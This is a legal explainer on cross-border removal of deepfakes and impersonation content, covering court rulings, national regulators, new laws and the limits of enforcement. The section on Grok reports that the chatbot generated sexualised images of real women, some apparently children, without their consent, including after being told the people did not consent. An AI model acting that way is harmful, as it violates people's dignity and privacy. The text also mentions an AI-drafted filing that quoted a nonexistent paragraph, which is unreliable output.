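Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor and television presenter, repeatedly found his face and voice in fake Facebook videos, including some for slimming products. He asked a court to make Meta act on versions he had not reported. On 4 March 2025, according to MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video*, the Frankfurt appeal court held in urgent proceedings that a host notified of one unlawful post must also block posts with equivalent content. Meta has to do this without being asked again, as heise's *Doctor wins in court* explains.

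His law firm, SKW Schwarz, describes the duty as covering "semantically identical" infringements, such as posts with the same text and picture but a different size, crop, colour or caption. An ordinary scammer's re-upload would often fit this description.

A notice about one video probably would not cover another with a new script. If the first video shows the doctor recommending diet pills and the next shows him recommending a heart drug, the platform could argue that it has to assess the second one separately. Another German court could also disagree with the Frankfurt court, and the Künast case over copies of a false quotation is still pending at the Federal Court of Justice.

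Software that matches picture and sound would save the victim from having to find every copy of a clip herself. Platforms can fairly object that, on its own, it would also block news programmes that show the clip to warn viewers, so a person should check the matches.

### Suing a platform from abroad

The Hirschhausen case crossed borders because Meta runs Facebook in Europe through an Irish company. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta in California over scam adverts that used his likeness. He also started a criminal case against the company in Australia, which prosecutors dropped in April 2024.

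Two months later a federal judge in California refused to dismiss his civil claim, finding that Section 230 did not clearly apply because Meta's own advertising tools might have helped to shape the adverts. There seems to have been no final judgment since. The ruling is useful to other foreign victims, but few could pay for such a long lawsuit.

### Impostor accounts

A victim should report an impostor account as impersonation, even if its pictures are also fake, because the moderator will then be expected to compare two identities. She should attach a link to her real profile and, if the platform requires it, an identity document. Impostors often block the person they imitate, so a friend may have to find the account and copy its address.

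A platform's first answer to a report can be quick and wrong. LG München I's *Beschluss v. 03.07.2025* (2025), an order of the Munich regional court, describes a man who reported a fake account in his name on the morning of 24 May 2025. Half an hour later the platform replied that it had found no violation. He objected, but four days later it gave the same answer, and the case went to court.

Victims who sue in Germany may be able to rely on German law, even if the platform is based in another country. OLG München's *Endurteil v. 20.01.2026* (2026), an appeal ruling about another profile, confirms that German law applied under a rule that lets victims choose the law of the place where the harm occurred. The DSA did not displace that rule.

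Parody accounts are much harder to remove than impostor accounts that ask the victim's friends for money. Platforms commonly allow an account that is clearly labelled as a parody, and a court may too.

### New rights in a face and a voice

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), Stampe hopes it will take effect at the new year. Earlier drafts had aimed for 31 March and then 1 July 2026, so this date may slip too.

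The bill would add the right to the Copyright Act, although the depicted person would not need to own any photo or recording. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the right would work through the DSA. A victim would send an ordinary EU notice and cite the new right as the reason the fake is illegal. That could make a notice about a cloned voice much easier to write. If the platform did nothing, the victim could go to court. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's account of an earlier draft, describes removal orders and compensation but no criminal penalty.

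The draft published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget, would extend the general protection to everyone, including foreign nationals. A separate right for performers would cover only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). But when the plan was agreed in 2025, the culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, said the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a fake could remain visible in other countries. For a victim in Berlin, the Danish right would be most useful against an advert aimed at Danes.

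Satire is the hardest part. Stampe says somebody turned her selfie into a video in which she appeared to speak, and that she found this intrusive even if it was labelled as satire. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Danish bill would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they are misinformation that seriously endangers others.

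Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected to an earlier draft because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a parliamentary question, asked the minister how the government would prevent unintended harm to free speech. Stampe answered in October that the courts would decide what counts as satire. But a platform would have to decide first, and platforms usually have an incentive to delete when in doubt.

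In the US, the main proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025. It would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. After a valid notice, platforms would have to remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible, and many would also have to use digital fingerprints to keep out copies. Civil liberties groups fear that these filters would block lawful speech.

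| | Status in early December 2026 | How it gets a fake removed | Foreigners | Parody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark's bill | Introduced in October, apparently not yet passed | EU notice, then a court | Covered, but the rules apply only in Denmark | Allowed, except for seriously dangerous misinformation |
| NO FAKES bill | Apparently not passed | Notice to the platform, then fingerprinting | The definition of an individual has no citizenship test | Allowed, along with news, comment and criticism |
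| US state laws | In force, but they differ | Usually a court order | Depends on the state and on which law the court applies | Generally allowed, partly because the US Constitution protects it |

Several US state laws already cover voices. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act expressly includes simulated voices, and California and New York restrict the use of a person's voice in advertising. None of these laws gives victims a fast notice procedure like the 48-hour rule, so they are better suited to suing a known advertiser than to stopping an anonymous one. In India, celebrities have obtained broad court orders without a special law (see the section on court orders).

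### The FTC's consultation on impersonation

The FTC's Impersonation Rule prohibits scammers from posing as a government body or a business, but it does not cover those who pose as a private person. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (March 2024) proposed extending the ban to impersonation of individuals and making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that impersonators would use their services. The FTC announced a hearing in December 2024, but the proposal does not seem to have become part of the rule.

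On 24 September 2026 the FTC began a new consultation on the role of platforms. *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them*, by the American consumer group Truth in Advertising, explains that the agency asked whether search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces should have duties over government and business impersonation scams. The FTC said platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) reports that the agency is concerned that platforms profit from optimising adverts whether or not the advertisers are legitimate.

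The agency has not yet proposed any wording. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, wants platforms to verify who buys their optimisation services, refuse confirmed impersonators and keep records of the adverts they sell. It cites FTC data showing that consumers reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, including scams that used no AI.

Advertiser checks would help impersonated people even if the rule never mentioned them, because the same anonymous accounts can run adverts impersonating both banks and doctors. But any new rule is probably far off, and this consultation would not by itself give an impersonated individual a right to removal. For now, a victim has an argument under the existing rule only if the advert also poses as a company or public body, for example by using a bank's logo.

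### The woman in Berlin

A colleague tells her about the advert and sends her a screen recording and the advertiser's name. She finds four versions in the platform's archive, all with the same script but different background music. Two target Germany and two target Austria. She saves all four and the name of the company that paid for them.

Her face does not appear in any of the four adverts, so a face-search tool would not help. Her lawyer sends an EU notice that lists the adverts, attaches a recording of her real voice, and cites the Hirschhausen decision as grounds for removing any further copies. Suppose the platform removes all four within a week and suspends the advertiser.

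Ten days later another colleague hears her voice recommending a different product, under a different advertiser's name. The script is new, so the platform may not have to treat the advert as equivalent to the old ones. She reports it as a new advert and adds the second payer's name to her log, which gives her two company names to send to a regulator.

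## Asking a national regulator or tribunal to order removal

When a victim sends a notice, the platform decides whether the fake comes down. Some countries also let victims go to a public body that can examine the image, order its removal and fine a company that disobeys. This is most useful when a platform has already refused. But each body applies its own country's law, and a platform may respond to a national order by hiding the fake only in that country.

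### Six systems compared

| System | Who can use it | Time allowed for removal | Penalty for a company | Effect abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner, Australia | The depicted person, if she or the person who posted the image lives in Australia | 24 hours after a formal notice, unless eSafety allows longer | More than A$800,000 | Can send notices to foreign services |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | People with a claim under the province's law (applicants abroad should ask first) | Immediately, once the applicant has delivered the order | C$5,000 a day, up to C$100,000 per penalty order | Orders deletion, but in 2026 excused a company that only geo-blocked |
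| Regulator and victim support centre, South Korea | Mainly people living in South Korea | The regulator aims to decide within 24 hours | Up to 3 per cent of related revenue | Asks foreign sites to delete, or blocks them in South Korea |
| Platform rules, India | The depicted person or someone acting for her | Two hours after her complaint, three after an official order | Loss of legal protection for users' posts | Depends on the company's business in India |
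| Online Safety Commission, Singapore | Victims with a connection to Singapore, such as citizens and permanent residents | Set in each order | S$500,000 | Can order internet providers to block a site |
| Ofcom, United Kingdom | Anyone can report a problem, but Ofcom does not decide individual cases | 48 hours under the new duty | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Covers foreign services with links to the UK |

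In India, a platform has two hours to act when the depicted person complains to it about a sexual fake or an impersonation, and she can appeal to a government panel if it refuses. The "three-hour rule" is a little misleading for victims because it applies to removal orders from a court or the government, which platforms had 36 hours to obey before February 2026. Civil liberties groups object that nobody can properly assess a political post in three hours, though a sexual fake is usually easier to judge.

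Britain's 48-hour duty needs checking before anybody relies on it. *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026), a trade press article from May, described it as a bill Parliament had yet to pass, while other accounts treat it as part of the new Crime and Policing Act. Ofcom announced on 18 May that its codes of practice would recommend hash matching for intimate images, including AI fakes. It expected the change to take effect in the autumn, if Parliament agreed.

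Singapore's commission is also new. Parliament passed the law in November 2025, and the government planned to open the commission in the first half of 2026. It was to cover five types of harm at first, including intimate image abuse, and add non-sexual fakes and impersonation later. A victim of a false advert should therefore ask whether the commission covers such cases yet.

Staff at South Korea's support centre search for copies, send the deletion requests and check for new uploads, free of charge. The other bodies mostly leave this work to victims.

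### What the bodies achieve

In 2025 eSafety reported a success rate of about 98 per cent in removing intimate images. It usually starts with an informal request, and many platforms cooperate without a formal notice. The Revenge Porn Helpline's rate is similar, at 94 per cent, but neither figure is a good guide to the chances of someone who reports a fake alone.

The South Korean centre helped 10,305 people in 2024 and made about 300,000 deletion requests. Of those people, 1,384 were victims of faked or edited images, more than three times as many as the year before. The number of requests does not show how many images disappeared. Most of the sites have servers abroad, and if they ignore a request, the regulator can only have Korean internet providers block them.

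British Columbia publishes better figures on speed. Its Civil Resolution Tribunal closed 148 intimate image claims in the year to March 2025, taking 58 days on average, with a median of 42 (*2024/2025 Annual Report*). It made a final decision in 102 of them, and the applicants withdrew or settled another 43. The B.C. government (2026) reported in March 2026 that the tribunal had resolved 389 of the 486 submissions it had received since January 2024. A submission counts as resolved when the tribunal has finished with the file, even if the image is still online. There seem to be no figures on how many images were removed.

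According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Intimate images* guide, applicants pay no fee for a protection order, can apply online, and don't have to know who posted the image. The law covers altered images, including deepfakes. But the tribunal doesn't send the order to anyone who took no part in the case, or check whether they obey it. Applicants have to deliver the order to each platform themselves and keep proof of when they did so, though a separate provincial service can help them. If they bring the claim against a particular person, that person will see the image as part of the evidence.

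Foreign companies can also defy a regulator. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in a US court, and its lawyers said it would not pay.

### The British Columbia order against X

The best-documented dispute over geo-blocking an intimate image involves a transgender woman in British Columbia whom the tribunal calls TR. CP24's *Elon Musk's X platform handed $100K penalty* (2025) reports that somebody altered an image to put her head on a masculine body. In March 2025 the tribunal ordered internet companies to remove and delete the image.

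X had received the order by 14 April. It hid the posts from viewers in Canada, explaining that it could not hide them in just one province, and left them visible everywhere else. One account kept posting the image. Each time TR reported a new copy, X promptly hid it in Canada.

In *Re X Corp* (2025), TR asked the Civil Resolution Tribunal to fine X. X argued briefly that the province's power ended at its border, so the order could require only geo-blocking. The vice chair, Eric Regehr, said he had no authority to decide constitutional questions and had to presume that the law was valid. The order required X to remove the image, and X had done less than that. Regehr saw no technical obstacle to removal, because X already deleted posts that broke its own terms.

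He imposed the maximum penalty of C$100,000, payable to the province. He wrote that geo-blocking "is really not a solution at all", since most of the world could still see the image and people in Canada could bypass the block with a VPN. TR received nothing for her time, partly because she had used AI to draft her reply, which quoted a paragraph that did not exist.

X asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the decision that November. X said in its petition that it had "promptly complied" by blocking the image in Canada, the Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in a B.C. government statement (2025) that X had chosen to fight a clear order instead of supporting a survivor.

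TR meanwhile applied for a second C$100,000 penalty because the image was still online. This time X sent detailed evidence, including a legal expert's opinion that the image would not be illegal in the United States and that American courts had refused to enforce Canadian orders about online content. In a decision published on 2 November 2026, Regehr found that X had still not met the strict terms of the order, but he refused the second penalty because X had made "every reasonable effort" by geo-blocking (Steacy, 2026, *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*).

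His main reason was comity, the principle that one country's law should not be read in a way that intrudes on another's sovereignty. The Canadian Press' *B.C. tribunal rules X can’t be fined* (2026) quotes him as saying that worldwide deletion would "govern a foreign corporation’s operations in a foreign country".

The Canadian Press says that Regehr reversed the first fine, but Steacy says that he only refused an additional one, and that no decision has appeared in X's court challenge to the first. Steacy's account is more likely to be right, because the decision she quotes treats the first penalty as something TR had already won.

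X also asked for its legal fees of roughly US$119,000, more than the C$100,000 fine it was trying to avoid. Regehr refused, partly because awarding them could discourage other victims from applying. X presumably cared less about the fine than about the precedent, because if one Canadian province could require worldwide deletion, many other governments could try it.

Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They're Both Wrong* makes that objection to worldwide orders. The objection is serious for political speech, because a government that bans criticism of its leader would want the same power. It is weaker for non-consensual sexual images, which many countries now ban. A tribunal could ask for evidence of where the image is lawful and require the platform to hide it everywhere else. Fewer people would then see the image than if it were blocked in only one country, and Canadian law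 would not be imposed on the others.

For victims in British Columbia, a free order that hides an image throughout Canada is still worth having, and smaller companies may obey it. But X deleted posts worldwide only when they broke its own terms, so TR's reports under those terms achieved more abroad than her order did. It's not clear why the terms did not cover every copy. She could now also request removal under the US 48-hour rule, although the expert's opinion suggests that X might dispute whether the rule covers this image.

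### The Australian ruling on a church stabbing

An Australian court had reached a similar result two years earlier over a real, non-sexual video. On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church during a livestreamed service. eSafety ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X hid them in Australia and refused to do more. The Federal Court then temporarily ordered X to hide the posts from all users worldwide, but X did not comply.

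On 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett declined to extend that order. Australia's Online Safety Act requires a company to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and he did not think a worldwide ban was a reasonable step. It would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see on an American service, and he expected American courts would not enforce it. eSafety dropped the case in June.

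The ruling doesn't prevent eSafety from asking for worldwide removal, and most platforms delete sexual fakes everywhere because their own rules ban them. The ruling matters when a platform refuses. Kennett was deciding whether to continue a temporary order, and his reasons depended partly on what the video showed, since footage of a violent crime can have news value. A court might weigh a sexual fake of a private person differently, but TR's case suggests a victim should not count on that.

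### The Australian penalty against Anthony Rotondo

eSafety has had more success against an individual. Anthony Rotondo posted sexual deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepFakes, a website that specialised in them. Information Age's *Australian man fined $350k for making AI deepfakes* counts 12 deepfakes of six women, posted between late 2022 and October 2023.

Rotondo was living in the Philippines when eSafety first ordered him to remove the images. He replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. eSafety took him to the Federal Court of Australia, which on 20 October 2023 ordered him to take all reasonable steps to get the images off the site, according to the court's *Warrant for Arrest*. The warrant accused him of contempt. By then he had travelled to Queensland, where police could arrest him, and that December the court fined him A$25,000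 for contempt.

In September 2025, almost two years after the case began, the court ordered him to pay the main penalty of A$343,500 (about A$28,600 for each deepfake), plus costs. It was the first penalty of its kind in Australia. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* notes that he had admitted posting the deepfakes.

He might never have faced the penalty if he had stayed abroad. It also did little to remove the images, because the website had already shut down, as Farid reports in *'Strong message': deepfake porn creator cops huge fine*. None of the money compensates the women. The case may deter other Australians who post such images under their own names, but it is less likely to deter anonymous uploaders in other countries.

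### Grok and the undressing of real people

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photos of real women on request. They replied to a woman's post and asked Grok to put her in a bikini or less, and Grok publicly posted the result underneath. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

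Regulators usually take months to act, but on this occasion several governments reacted within days:

| Date in 2026 | What governments did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India ordered X to review Grok and report back within 72 hours | |
| 9 January | | Limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app remained open to others |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | Told India that it had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts |
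| 12 January | Ofcom opened an investigation into X | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Said Grok on X would stop editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users, and that it would geo-block the generation of such images where they are illegal |
| Mid-January | The Philippines blocked Grok | |
| 21 January to 1 February | The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks | Gave these governments assurances about its safeguards |
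| 26 January | The European Commission opened proceedings under the DSA | |

In February French police searched X's Paris offices, and the Irish data protection authority opened its own inquiry. A British law making it a crime to create sexual fakes of adults without consent also took effect.

The first change, the paywall, satisfied almost nobody. The British government called it insulting to victims because it turned an unlawful service into a premium one. The broader restriction came five days later, about three weeks after the images began to spread. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia probably sped it up, as did the threat of fines in Britain and pressure from California, but their effects are impossible to separate.

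X did not publish a list of the countries where it considered such images illegal, so a woman whose country had no such law could not tell whether Grok would still undress her in images for a local user. The announcement also did not clearly cover Grok's own app and website. In early February Reuters published a test in which nine reporters uploaded photos of themselves or one another and told Grok that the people shown did not consent. Grok made sexualised versions in response to 45 of the first 55 requests, and 29 of 43 in a second round. The reporters were in the US and Britain, where Ofcom was already investigating.

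The restrictions therefore reduced the number of new images on X but did not end them, and they did even less about existing ones. The only sizeable removal X reported to a government at the time was the 3,500 items in India, about one in 850 of the estimated total. The comparison is rough because the estimate includes images of people who may have consented or do not exist, and X may have deleted others without announcing it. The Michigan researchers studying these images still found plenty to collect in February and March, weeks after the change. Each woman shown still had to report every image herself.

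The Commission's proceedings will not do this for her either. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok to its service in the EU. X could receive a large fine and still not have to find any old images, unless the Commission also obtains a commitment to search for them.

### Bans on the tools

After Grok, EU lawmakers moved to regulate the software itself. ComplexDiscovery reports that negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The deal would ban selling AI systems in the EU if their purpose is to create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It would also ban selling general systems there without reasonable safety measures against such images, and using any system to create them.

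The second part matters most for a general chatbot like Grok, but nobody has yet settled what "reasonable" means. Subject to formal adoption, companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That was only a few days ago, so it is too early to tell whether the ban works.

Minnesota has also passed a ban on undressing tools, and xAI has sued the state over it. American laws of this kind will probably face two objections, one based on free speech and the other on section 230, which may or may not protect a company whose own software creates the image. The outcome matters to foreign victims too, because xAI, which makes Grok, is American. A US law could change the tool itself, whereas an EU ban might only lead a company to withdraw the function from Europe.

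In September 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a company in Britain whose nudify services drew about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. In November the company blocked Australian users. The block protects Australian schoolgirls from classmates who don't know how to use a VPN. But the services stayed open elsewhere, and the block did not delete the images Australians had already made.

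### The woman in Berlin

Most of these bodies have no reason to help her. She has no connection with Singapore, South Korea or British Columbia, and her Canadian cousin lives in Toronto, outside British Columbia. Ofcom does not rule on individual images. A German order would add nothing for the copy already geo-blocked in Germany, and TR's experience suggests that a Canadian order might only get that copy blocked in Canada as well.

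Australia is worth checking because its law also covers images posted by somebody who lives there. She goes back through her log and finds that the uploader on one of the ten pornographic sites uses the same name and profile picture as a car enthusiast in Brisbane. She sends eSafety the links and screenshots and says the match may be a coincidence.

Suppose eSafety identifies the man and orders him to remove the video. He has an Australian address and could face a fine, so he deletes it within a day. He says he found the video on another site and did not make it. She adds that site to her log.

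Ten copies remain: nine on pornographic sites, and the one that only viewers outside Germany can see.

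## Obtaining a court order that reaches abroad

A court can order a platform to delete a fake and fine it for refusing, but the court has real power only over companies that have something to lose in its country. A victim's lawyer should therefore find out where the platform has offices and money before choosing where to sue.

### Which court can hear the case

In the EU, the Brussels I Regulation governs civil claims against defendants based there. A victim can sue a company in the country where it has its seat or in the country where the harm occurred. For online attacks on reputation or privacy, the EU Court of Justice decided in 2011 that the latter includes the country where the victim has the centre of her interests, usually where she lives.

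If the defendant is outside the EU, each member state applies its own rules on whether its courts can hear the case. German courts will hear a case about a foreign website if the content has a clear connection with Germany. The GDPR also lets people sue in the EU country where they live if a company misuses their personal data.

American courts look mainly at the defendant's links with the state where the victim sues.

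| Where the victim sues | Platform's company is in the EU | Platform's company is in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Her home | An EU court can hear the whole claim, including removal | An EU court applies its national rules or the GDPR; a US court needs activity that the company directed at that state |
| The platform's seat | The court can hear the whole claim | The court can hear the claim, but may decline if a foreign court is clearly more suitable |
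| Another country where people saw the fake | An EU court can award compensation for the harm there, but not order removal | It depends on that country's rules |

The big American platforms run their European services through Irish companies, so a German victim can often sue an EU company in her own city and may not need to sue the American parent.

### Which law the court applies

A German court doesn't automatically apply German law. The EU's common rules on which law applies cover most civil wrongs but not privacy and defamation, so each country sets its own. In Germany the victim may choose the law of the place where the harm occurred, as the Munich appeal court confirmed in the fake-profile case. She must choose early in the first-instance proceedings, so her lawyer should put the choice in the claim.

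Even if a Californian judge agreed to apply German privacy law, section 230, which gives platforms immunity for users' posts, would probably still protect the platform. American courts have applied section 230 even where the harm occurred abroad, for example in a 2019 appeal ruling on claims against Facebook over attacks in Israel.

### Delivering the claim to a foreign company

A case can't normally proceed until the defendant has formally received the court papers, a step called service. The 1965 Hague Service Convention governs service between Germany and the US. The German court sends the papers, usually with a translation, to an American central authority, which arranges delivery. This can take months. Service in Ireland is simpler because EU rules allow courts to use registered post, although a company may refuse papers in a language it doesn't understand.

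Skipping these steps can make an order useless. In February 2025 a federal judge in Florida found that the American video platform Rumble did not have to obey orders from a Brazilian judge, because nobody had served the orders through a treaty process or asked an American court to enforce them.

Service is much quicker if the platform has local lawyers. In the Delhi High Court case *X And Anr vs John Doe And Ors* (2026), lawyers for three online companies accepted the papers in the courtroom. ("X" there stands for a claimant whose name is withheld, not the platform.) In the same court's *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), the party list gives Indian office addresses for Meta and the platform X, and the same addresses for several Facebook, Instagram and X accounts whose owners the claimant presumably could not locate.

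If nobody can find a site's operator, a German court can allow service by public notice. The victim may then win a default judgment, but the operator can ignore it.

### How much an order can cover

The most important EU ruling is the European Court of Justice's *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). In April 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' refugee policy, with a photo of the party's leader, and added a comment that the Austrian courts found defamatory. In July the leader asked Facebook to delete the comment. Facebook did not, and in December a Vienna court ordered it to stop publishing her picture with the same allegations or others of equivalent meaning. Facebook then blocked the post only in Austria.

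Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether ordering a platform to remove copies of illegal content conflicts with the EU rule against making hosting providers monitor everything their users post. The Court of Justice found that a national court may order the removal of identical copies, whoever posted them. The order may also cover equivalent content if the message is essentially unchanged and the order identifies what to look for, such as the person's name. Any differences from the original must be small enough that the platform doesn't have to make its own legal assessment.

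The judges had defamatory words in mind, but the Frankfurt court in the Hirschhausen case required much the same for fake videos. A newly generated fake of the same woman is harder to deal with, because the platform would have to work out whether it shows her. Her lawyer could ask for an order covering any sexual image with her face, but the platform would probably object that this requires running facial recognition on every upload.

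The court noted that the EU's e-commerce directive sets no territorial limit, so a national court may order worldwide removal "within the framework of the relevant international law". The judges did not explain what that framework allows or decide whether Facebook had to delete this comment worldwide.

The DSA now requires an order to cover no more territory than is strictly necessary. According to its preamble, an order should normally apply only in the country that issued it, unless the content breaks EU law directly or the rights at stake require more. A victim who wants worldwide removal should therefore rely on the GDPR as well as national law, and expressly ask for worldwide effect.

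### Indian orders against AI fakes

Judges in Delhi have become some of the most active in the world on AI fakes, mostly at the request of famous people. The Week (2026) reports that in May 2026 one judge ordered X to remove a video in which the politician Shashi Tharoor appeared to praise Pakistan's diplomacy. The court also told Meta to keep some Instagram reels inaccessible. Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi HC Orders Removal Of Fake, Obscene Content Targeting Kangana Ranaut* (2026) reports that the actress and politician won an order in October. Most such orders are interim, but Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes* describes a permanent one for the television journalist Rajat Sharma.

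People who aren't celebrities can get orders too. Prokerala's *Delhi HC directs Meta to remove deepfake image of woman* (2026) reports that in September a judge gave Meta 24 hours to remove content about a woman who said somebody had used AI to put her in a picture with the prime minister. The judge also ordered the police to protect her.

The January case shows how much one order can do. Two online creators sued after one of them discovered, around October 2025, that her face was on pornographic videos. On 13 January the court:

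- ordered the uploaders, the pornographic sites and the platforms to remove the listed pages
- ordered Google to delist specified pages
- allowed the creators to report identical copies later without a new case
- told the Indian government to have the sites blocked
- ordered the platforms to disclose what they knew about the uploaders

If a platform doubts whether a newly reported page falls under the order, it can ask the creators for clarification, and they can go back to the judge. This is a sensible way to handle equivalent content, because the platform doesn't have to decide difficult cases itself. The court hid the creators' names, but the published order still names their channel. Anyone asking for anonymity should check the draft order for details like that.

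India's position on worldwide orders is unsettled. In 2019 the yoga teacher and businessman Swami Ramdev sued over videos based on a critical book about him. A single judge ordered Facebook, Google and Twitter to block worldwide any of the material that users had uploaded from India. According to the Indian legal news site Bar and Bench, she reasoned that if platforms hid it only in India, people there could still reach it through a VPN, leaving her order "completely toothless". The companies appealed, according to SFLC.in's *Facebook, Inc. Vs. Swami Ramdev & Ors*, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026.

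Ramdev went back to court in February 2026, this time over AI fakes in which he appeared to endorse medicines and a brand of alcohol. The Delhi High Court's *Swami Ramdev versus John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026) records that his lawyer no longer pressed for a worldwide order because of the pending appeal. The judge gave the platforms 72 hours to remove the listed content, and the order applies only in India.

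### Arguments over worldwide orders

The case for worldwide orders is strongest when the fake concerns somebody's private life. A victim's relatives, colleagues and future employers may live anywhere, and without a worldwide order she may have to sue again in every country where the fake matters to her.

The main objection to orders that reach abroad is that the strictest country would set the limits of speech for everybody. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 warns in *CJEU judgment in Facebook Ireland case is threat to online free speech* that national courts could force companies to remove posts by users in other countries. The law firm Reed Smith (2019) reports a further criticism, that the Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling contradicts the same court's judgment from the previous month that Google need not apply the EU's "right to be forgotten" worldwide. The contradiction is smaller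 than it looks, because the court also left national authorities free in the Google case to order worldwide delisting after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

Ramdev's 2026 case suggests that the worry about speech is justified. The platforms agreed that 28 links should come down and disputed another 32, arguing that some were satire. The judge ordered the removal of 14 of the disputed links and put off deciding on the rest. Twelve of the 14 were posts showing Ramdev being treated by doctors, and most mocked him for it. X's lawyer pointed out that he had publicly called conventional medicine "stupid and bankrupt". In the list attached to the order, his side objected that these posts ridiculed him, but did not call the picture a fake. A worldwide order would have hidden the posts from readers in every country.

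One of two compromises Indian lawyers have discussed is the 2019 judge's distinction, under which Indian law applies worldwide to content uploaded from India. This has some logic, since those uploaders are subject to Indian law anyway, but it doesn't cover content uploaded from abroad.

A court can instead order the uploader to delete the post, which removes it everywhere without telling a foreign company what to show its users. Meta's lawyer suggested this in a defamation case that did not involve AI, described in Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court orders blocking of defamatory articles*. The judge gave the uploaders 24 hours to delete the posts. If they did not, the platforms had to block the posts in India. This approach works only if the uploader is identifiable and afraid of the court. The claimant was a US citizen, so living abroad does not rule out an Indian order, though her family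 was well known in India.

As in the British Columbia dispute, the objection is weaker for sexual fakes of private people than for satire. A court should limit an order against a satirical fake of a politician to its own country, even though some people will bypass the block.

### Enforcing an order in another country

Judgments are fairly easy to enforce across the EU. A Berlin judgment is enforceable in Ireland without separate approval there, and an Irish court could refuse only on narrow grounds. A German court can fine a company up to €250,000 each time it breaks an order to stop publishing something. The money goes to the state, but the EU Court of Justice has accepted that other member states can enforce this kind of fine.

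Outside the EU, no general treaty helps. The 2019 Hague *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* has been in force since September 2023, but Article 2 excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which cover most claims about a fake.

A lawyer might argue that a claim about a false advert is really about consumer protection. Even if that argument succeeds, the treaty covers judgments on civil wrongs mainly where they involve death, physical injury or damage to property, or where the defendant lived in the country of the judgment or accepted its court. It also excludes interim measures, which include most quick removal orders. Countries may still use their own law to enforce judgments that the treaty does not cover. The US has signed the treaty but does not seem to have ratified it.

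### Obstacles in the United States

Section 230 defeats most claims for defamation or invasion of privacy against the platform itself. It has an exception for intellectual property, but appeal courts disagree about whether that exception covers the right of publicity. In *Hepp v. Facebook*, which Louk cites, a Philadelphia newsreader sued over adverts that used her photo. The appeal court there let her claim proceed in 2021, whereas the appeal court that covers California had rejected that reading of the exception in 2007.

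Suing the uploader instead may not force the platform to remove the content. In 2018 California's Supreme Court ruled that the review site Yelp did not have to obey an order to delete reviews, although the claimant had won her defamation case against the person who wrote them. Some platforms still choose to act on such judgments.

The SPEECH Act of 2010 limits when American courts can enforce a defamation judgment that a victim has won abroad. A court may enforce the judgment only if the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or if the victim would have won under American law too. If the defendant is a platform, the judgment must also be consistent with section 230. The platform can ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable, and a victim who loses on enforcement may have to pay the platform's legal fees.

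The Act's definition of defamation includes claims that false speech caused distress or showed somebody in a false light. Platforms could argue that this covers any deepfake, so it is safer to base the foreign claim on the lack of consent. A sexual fake violates the depicted person's right to her image even if it is labeled as fake. Louk notes that the supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, so an American judge might not see a German order about such an image as an attack on free speech. That would help against an uploader in Ohio, but the platform could still rely on section 230.

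Newer proposals would give American companies more protection. Wyoming's GRANITE Act, a bill promoted by one of 4chan's lawyers, would let people and companies there sue foreign governments that try to penalise speech protected in the US. It is aimed at regulators such as Ofcom, and private victims are not the obvious target. Congress does not seem to have passed a general protection of this kind, but a victim should have a lawyer check before paying for enforcement.

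An American ruling doesn't cancel the foreign order, however. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that required Google to delist a company's websites worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal court in California that section 230 made the order unenforceable in the US. A Canadian judge still refused to change the order, because nothing in American law forbade Google to obey it. A platform with offices and customers in the victim's country may therefore have to comply or pay penalties.

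### When platforms comply and when they geo-block

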